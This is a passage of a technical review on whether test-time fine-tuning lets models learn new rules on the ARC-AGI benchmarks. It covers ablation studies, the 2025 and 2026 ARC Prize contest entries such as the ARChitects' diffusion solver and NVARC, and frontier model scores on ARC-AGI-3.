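In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, Ouellette (2025) controlled what the models had seen. The 14 training tasks used simple operations: mirroring a grid, shifting it by one cell and turning its coloured cells green. Most of the seven test tasks combined these operations in new ways, so the experiment mainly tests whether the models can recombine operations they have already seen.

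For test-time fine-tuning, Ouellette used ironbar's contest system but trained its language model from scratch on the 14 tasks and removed augmentations that could turn a training task into a test task. The main competitor, GridCoder 2, writes a program one instruction at a time and runs each instruction before choosing the next. With three minutes per puzzle, GridCoder 2 solved 80% and test-time fine-tuning solved 10%.

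This is good evidence that fine-tuning without broad earlier training is poor at recombination. It is weaker evidence about which of the two methods is better, because GridCoder 2 had a hand-written language of 34 basic operations and could check its programs against known outputs. Without the search, its network also scored only 10%. Even with 11 more operations, the language could express solutions to at most 18 of the ARC-AGI-2 training tasks, and GridCoder 2 solved 15 of them, or 1.5% of the full training set.

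Ouellette then put the missing parts of the fine-tuning system back:

| Original language-model weights | All augmentations | Test-time fine-tuning | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 50% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 36% |
| No | No | Yes | 10% |

Ouellette concludes that fine-tuning works mainly by eliciting knowledge from earlier training that the model otherwise fails to use. Augmentation can easily turn a new rule into a familiar one. For example, one test task was to shift a grid to the left. The model trained from scratch had trained on shifting grids to the right, and mirroring those examples produces shifts to the left. It solved none of the test puzzles for this task without the extra augmentations and 90% with them.

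Ouellette also cites Sun and Dredze, who found that extra pre-training can produce gains that appear only after fine-tuning. MindsAI's base model fits this pattern, since its heavier training helped mainly once fine-tuning began.

But the results for individual tasks favour fine-tuning more than Ouellette's conclusion does. With the original weights in place, the two largest gains were on tasks that combine three operations. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 10% to 80% on a task that mirrors the grid, shifts it and mirrors it along the other axis, and from 0% to 90% on a task that turns the coloured cells green and shifts them up and to the right. Rotating or mirroring the grids of a training task can't produce either rule.

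The language model's original training data may well have included flips and shifts of matrices, as Ouellette suggests, but it seems much less likely to have included these exact sequences. Recombination of known parts therefore explains these two results better than elicitation of a complete rule, although each task had only ten puzzles.

Cole and Osman could fairly object that training from scratch on 14 tasks removes the broad preparation their method depends on. Ouellette's best reply is that once a model has this preparation, nobody can be sure the test rules are new to it. A stronger experiment would train a model broadly on a fully known dataset that leaves out selected combinations and concepts.

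### Evidence from ablations and program synthesis

Akyürek and colleagues tested the components of test-time training on 80 public evaluation tasks, using a Llama model with one billion parameters. Fine-tuning raised the number of solved tasks from 5 to 29. (They print 5 and 29 as percentages, but they also equate a loss of 11 tasks with 38%, which is correct only if 29 is the number of tasks solved.) Without the augmentations, the fine-tuned model solved 16 fewer tasks.

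A more informative change was to train on each demonstration pair without the others as context, which reduced the number of tasks solved by 11. The drop suggests that much of the benefit of fine-tuning comes from practice at reading the demonstrations. If fine-tuning worked mainly by storing the rule in the weights, training on isolated pairs should still do fairly well, because each pair is an example of the rule. However, isolated pairs also differ more from the format of the final test, which may explain part of the drop.

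The same pattern appeared on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly language-based reasoning tasks. Ordinary prompting with ten examples scored 50.5%, training on isolated pairs 51.5% and the full method 57.8%. Matching brackets was among the tasks that improved most, while the score for evaluating Boolean expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that test-time training helps a model adapt to regular patterns but does little for step-by-step computation.

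Ouellette objects that these experiments can't show that the model learned new kinds of task, because its earlier training may overlap with the public test tasks. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge possible leakage. Their best system, which also used program synthesis, scored about 62% on the public set but 47.5% on the semi-private one. They suggest that the semi-private tasks may differ more from the training data.

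Another way to look for new rules is to compare fine-tuned models with models that write programs. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found, as mentioned earlier, that the two approaches solved different tasks. Both used the same base model and the same synthetic problems, so neither architecture nor data explains the difference. Chance doesn't explain it either, because models of the same kind tended to solve the same tasks even when retrained from different random starting points. Programs were better at counting and at combining several concepts, while direct prediction was better at perceptual judgements such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical.

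In Li and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning raised the transductive model's score from 29.1% to 39.25%, and scoring its answers under several augmentations raised it to 43%, but the program-writing model still solved many tasks that the transductive model missed. If fine-tuning fully taught the transductive model each new rule, this difference should mostly disappear.

Akyürek and colleagues applied their fine-tuning method to Li and colleagues' transductive model. Of the tasks that programs solved, the model could then solve 73.5%, up from 42.2%. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning helps the model learn systematic patterns like those in programs. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because the model was solving more tasks overall. It also still missed about a quarter of those tasks.

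### Chollet's interpretation

Chollet and the other contest organisers see test-time fine-tuning as recombination. They say it combines a vast number of specialised functions already present in the model's weights, but only shallowly, whereas program search combines a small set of general operations in deep, complex ways. In comments on OpenAI's o3 that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Chollet likewise lists test-time training as one viable approach to "test-time knowledge recombination".

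This is an interpretation, and the organisers don't measure how deep the recombination goes, but it fits the experiments better than either extreme. Ouellette's pretrained model handled new sequences of two or three operations after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that direct prediction was weaker when a task combined many concepts.

Frozen models can solve some unfamiliar tasks just from the demonstrations. Cole and Osman report 18% on the private set for their large model with AIRV alone, and Li and colleagues report the same score there for a transductive model without test-time training. These scores are far below the contest's best, but they contradict the organisers' claim that no transductive solver without test-time training scores above 11%. The organisers overstate the evidence when they treat that claim as proof that frozen models can't generalise to new tasks.

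### Weights that last for one puzzle

The ICML version of the ARChitects' solver doesn't carry its fine-tuned weights from one puzzle to the next, so it can't accumulate knowledge across puzzles. The model could still form a general concept while fine-tuning on one puzzle, but it would lose that concept when the next puzzle begins. The solver's scores therefore don't measure whether what the model learned is reusable.

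Akyürek and colleagues have some indirect evidence on this. On ARC, their model solved seven fewer tasks with one shared set of added weights trained on all the puzzles than with a separate set for each. They think the puzzles interfere with one another because they look alike but have different rules. In the earlier formula, the gradients of two puzzles can point in opposing directions. On BIG-Bench Hard, where written instructions make the tasks easy to tell apart, sharing one set of weights improved the score. For instance, training on logical deduction with five objects also helped with three objects.

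What a model learns at test time can thus carry over between closely related tasks. A direct test on ARC would be to fine-tune a model on one puzzle and then try the resulting weights on other puzzles, some with the same concept and some without it. ConceptARC would suit this test well because it already groups its puzzles by concept. If the weights helped mainly on puzzles with the same concept, and the original training data was known to lack that concept, the result would support MindsAI's claim much better than a contest score can.

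## The same teams on harder benchmarks, 2025 and 2026

If fine-tuning only shallowly recombines what a model already knows, it should do worse on puzzles that chain more rules together. ARC-AGI-2, which replaced the original tasks in the 2025 contest, has more of these puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks designed to resist brute-force search, with larger grids, more colours and rules that a solver has to apply in sequence. The format is unchanged. The public evaluation, semi-private and private sets have 120 tasks each, and at least two people solved each task within two guesses.

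### The 2025 contest

The organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), reports that 1,455 teams competed between March and November 2025. Each entry had 12 hours on four L4 graphics cards to answer the 240 tasks in the semi-private and private sets combined. The live leaderboard showed semi-private scores, and the private set decided the prizes.

In the final results from ARC Prize (2025), NVARC won with 24.03%, ahead of the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%. The fourth-place team scored 6.67%. The top three teams all fine-tuned on the test tasks. On the live leaderboard, the ARChitects had scored 21.67% and MindsAI 15.42%, and ARC Prize still gives 15.42% in its summary of MindsAI's system. Each set has only 120 tasks, so chance could explain drops of this size, but so could tuning to the leaderboard.

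### The ARChitects' diffusion model

The ARChitects (2025) spent the first half of the contest improving their 2024 method. They began fine-tuning separately on each task, and they made the search 4.7 times faster by guessing 16 to 32 tokens ahead. This let them lower the search threshold from 17% to 7% and examine many more candidates. By August they reached 16.94% on the live leaderboard.

They had also come to think the method was too weak for some kinds of puzzle. An autoregressive model, which writes a grid one token at a time, can't go back and change an early cell. Theirs had particular trouble with diagonal lines, simulations and puzzles that call for trial and error. For their final entry they switched to LLaDA-8B, a masked-diffusion language model. Such a model learns to fill in hidden tokens wherever they occur, so it can predict every cell of the output at once.

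The ARChitects also changed how the model represents position. Most language models number tokens along a single line, so in a grid 30 cells wide, a cell is one step from its right-hand neighbour but about 31 steps from the cell directly below. The team instead gave each cell a two-dimensional position, using an encoding that covers diagonals and other directions as well as rows and columns.

To solve a task, the model starts from an output grid in which every cell is masked, and gives each cell a probability for each colour. The solver can then feed the model a blend, such as three-quarters of one colour and one-quarter of another, instead of picking a single colour, because the model represents every token as a list of numbers. The solver also adds the mask symbol to every cell. The ARChitects think the model learned in training to treat a mask as a sign that a cell needs work, so it revises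 the whole grid. The solver repeats this for 102 steps, with a fresh start halfway and a different augmentation each time, and submits the two grids that came up most often.

This method needs the size of the output grid in advance. A second model predicted the size correctly for about 85% of the evaluation tasks. When given the correct size, the solver got about 30.5% of the evaluation tasks right, so the two models together should have scored about 26%. The ARChitects take the lower leaderboard score of 21.67% as a sign of some overfitting to the evaluation tasks.

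The system still used test-time fine-tuning, with 128 LoRA training steps on each task. The ARChitects report no score without it, so its contribution is unknown. The rise from 16.94% to 21.67% doesn't isolate the effect of diffusion either, because the team had 16 H100 GPUs for the last two weeks and made its biggest gains after scaling up training. On the other hand, the team found the trick of masking every cell only five days before the deadline, so the model never trained on its own intermediate answers.

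### MindsAI and NVARC

MindsAI had by then joined Tufa Labs, a research lab in Zurich. ARC Prize describes the team's 2025 entry as a heavily engineered version of test-time fine-tuning with augmentation ensembles, tokenizer dropout and new pre-training techniques. An augmentation ensemble combines predictions from several transformed copies of a task, as AIRV did. Tokenizer dropout normally means randomly varying how a text is split into tokens. The row 0030 might reach the model as four single digits one time and as 00 and 30 the next. This variation keeps the model from depending on one encoding of a grid, just as rotating the grid keeps it from depending on one orientation. ARC Prize gives no separate scores for these additions.

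NVARC consisted of Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of the chipmaker NVIDIA. Their main component was an improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 method. They trained a model on a large set of synthetic puzzles, then fine-tuned it on each test puzzle. NVIDIA describes the model as having four billion parameters, half the size of the ARChitects' model. NVARC generated its puzzles in stages before the scored run, so much of the heavy computation did not count toward the 12-hour limit.

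NVARC combined this model with parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a network by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau with seven million parameters. That network keeps a current answer and a hidden working state, and improves the answer in up to 16 steps. It scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself.

The ARChitects had tried synthetic puzzles too, but only about one in every 50 to 100 seemed new and interesting, and adding 150 of them didn't help enough for the team to continue. NVARC's win suggests that synthetic data is worth the effort on a larger scale, though NVARC's different base model and recursive components may also have contributed.

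Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues give more detailed evidence that earlier training helps. Like MindsAI, they fine-tuned LongT5 at test time, and they reached 27.08% on the semi-private set with about 200 million parameters. A team called Giotto.ai led the live leaderboard with the same score during the contest, but it isn't in the final results.

Their first submission used a small Llama model and scored 3.75%. Switching to LongT5 raised the score to 7.08%, and fixing an error that had left half of the hidden tasks unanswered raised it to 12.08%. "Grokking", which means training long after a model fits its training data, brought it to 19.86%. Reading the grids in alternative orders brought it to 25.00%, and training the model to repair damaged tasks as well as solve them produced the remaining improvement.

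None of these steps added test-time fine-tuning, so they don't show how much it contributed. Better preparation did bring large gains in a system that also fine-tunes, which fits Cole and Osman's view that preparation and fine-tuning work together.

### What the drop from ARC-AGI-1 can show

The ARChitects' private-set score fell to less than a third of its 2024 level, and MindsAI's to less than a quarter, although both teams had improved their methods. Smaller systems that researchers ran on both benchmarks fell by even more:

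| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARChitects (private sets, different systems) | 53.5% | 16.53% |
| MindsAI (private sets, different systems) | 55.5% | 12.64% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | 7% |
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% |

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch at test time on the training puzzles and the evaluation puzzles' demonstrations. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, trains a new network of 76,000 parameters on a single puzzle, with no other data. Its 20% score on ARC-AGI-1 is the clearest evidence that a network can sometimes learn a rule from one puzzle's examples alone, though a network's design can also build in useful assumptions. The method barely works on the harder tasks.

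Tighter computing limits don't seem to explain the drop. In 2024 an entry had about seven minutes per task on two T4 cards. In 2025 it had three minutes per task on four newer L4 cards, which is at least a comparable amount of computation. But larger grids take more computation to process.

The tasks changed in ways that would lower a solver's score even if it learned rules equally well. A model that gets each cell right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, will complete a 10×10 grid without error about 90% of the time, but a 20×20 grid only 67% of the time. A solver that carries out each step of a rule correctly 70% of the time will get through three steps only 34% of the time. ARC-AGI-2 also has fewer tasks that suit brute force, and the teams had only 120 public tasks of matching difficulty to learn from, compared with 400 for the first benchmark.

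So the drop is good evidence that the 2024 scores didn't reflect a general ability to work out new rules from a few examples. It also fits the view that fine-tuning recombines known rules only shallowly. But it can't show whether the solvers failed to find the longer rules or found them and made mistakes applying them.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) added a solver with no neural network to NVARC's system, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. The solver looks for short programs that fit the demonstrations, and on its own it solved 13.33% of the public tasks. Program search evidently found some answers that a fine-tuned model missed, as it had on ARC-AGI-1.

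### ARC-AGI-2 in 2026

A year later, four teams passed the 85% target on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. As in 2024, entries had to run without internet access.

The jump from 24% shows that small offline systems could score higher than they did in 2025. It is less clear whether fine-tuning produced the jump, because Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and "test-time adaptation" in general, a term that covers both fine-tuning and search with fixed weights. Jeroen Cottaar, a member of Tufa Labs' ARC-AGI-3 team, had said in July that huge amounts of training data were winning the ARC-AGI-2 contest. If the final winners also used that approach, Chollet's objection to training on generated tasks applies to them even more than to MindsAI.

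### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and a set of legal actions, but has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Scores also depend on efficiency. The score on each level is the ratio of the human baseline's action count to the system's, squared, so a system that takes 40 actions where the baseline is 20 gets 25%.

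Test-time fine-tuning on the earlier benchmarks depended on solved examples, and a new game comes with none. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), Dries Smit of Tufa Labs said he had wanted to use test-time training, as on ARC-AGI-2, for StochasticGoose, the lab's entry in a 2025 preview contest. But he explained that the only reward came from finishing a level, and a player never returns to a finished level, so the system couldn't practise different routes.

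Smit also tried rewarding the system for exploring situations whose outcomes it predicted badly, but couldn't get this working in the two weeks available. The final entry used a network that learned during play which actions changed the picture. It won the preview with 12.58%, so learning at test time helped, but Smit conceded that this was not the kind of abstraction Chollet was looking for. ARC Prize then made the games harder and began penalising wasted actions.

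For the main contest, the team turned to a language model that writes and runs Python. This system, The Duck, won the first milestone prize in the summer (ARC Prize, 2026). Smit said predicting actions directly from the frames generalised badly. Fine-tuning a model on whole games was also hard because a game can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A language model already has concepts such as a maze, and once it has inferred a game's rules, it can write an ordinary search program to plan a route.

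The team found two problems relevant to the case for fine-tuning. Stefano Viel said it is extremely hard for an agent to abandon a wrong initial hypothesis, such as that the goal is to empty the energy bar. This is close to the "framing" problem that Cole and Osman hoped fine-tuning would solve, but here the agent has no known answers to correct it. Smit said that rotating a game or swapping its colours makes it significantly harder, both for people and for the team's system. On ARC-AGI-1, such changes had almost no downside and supplied most of the practice material.

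These views are the ARC-AGI-3 team's, not those of MindsAI's founders. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists Smit as lead developer of StochasticGoose and Jack Cole as an adviser and reviewer. Neither Cole nor Osman was among the five people who discussed the 2026 system. Faisal says Tufa Labs later won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but doesn't say how closely the final entry resembled The Duck.

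### Frontier models with fixed weights

The largest commercial models have also overtaken the 2025 contest scores without fine-tuning on each task. In December 2025 the best verified commercial model was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 a task, compared with NVARC's 24% at $0.20. A system that repeatedly checked and revised Gemini 3 Pro's answers reached 54% at about $30 a task. By the launch of ARC-AGI-3, The Decoder was calling both earlier benchmarks effectively saturated.

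ARC-AGI-3 took only a few months longer. Frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026, and Faisal gives these scores for December:

| Model | Standard setup | Provider's own setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The setups differ in what information they carry forward. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard setup keeps notes the model selects, while the provider's setup preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. Neither setup retrains the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining and condensing the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled that model's scores.

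Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, also left the models' weights unchanged. They had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far and use it to plan. This method scored about 99% on the public games when a second model retried the games on which the first did badly.

A system can therefore adapt to an unfamiliar game by changing its context, without changing its weights. This is strong evidence that high scores don't require test-time fine-tuning, but little evidence of what fine-tuning can do for a small model on a contest budget. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the standard setup in September cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, while contest entries had nine hours on one graphics card for 110 games.

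Models that score highly with fixed weights may also have benefited from earlier training on ARC material. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older puzzles, the model used the benchmark's correct colour names in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. ARC Prize concluded that its training data probably included a good deal of ARC material, and that this raised scores by an unknown amount.
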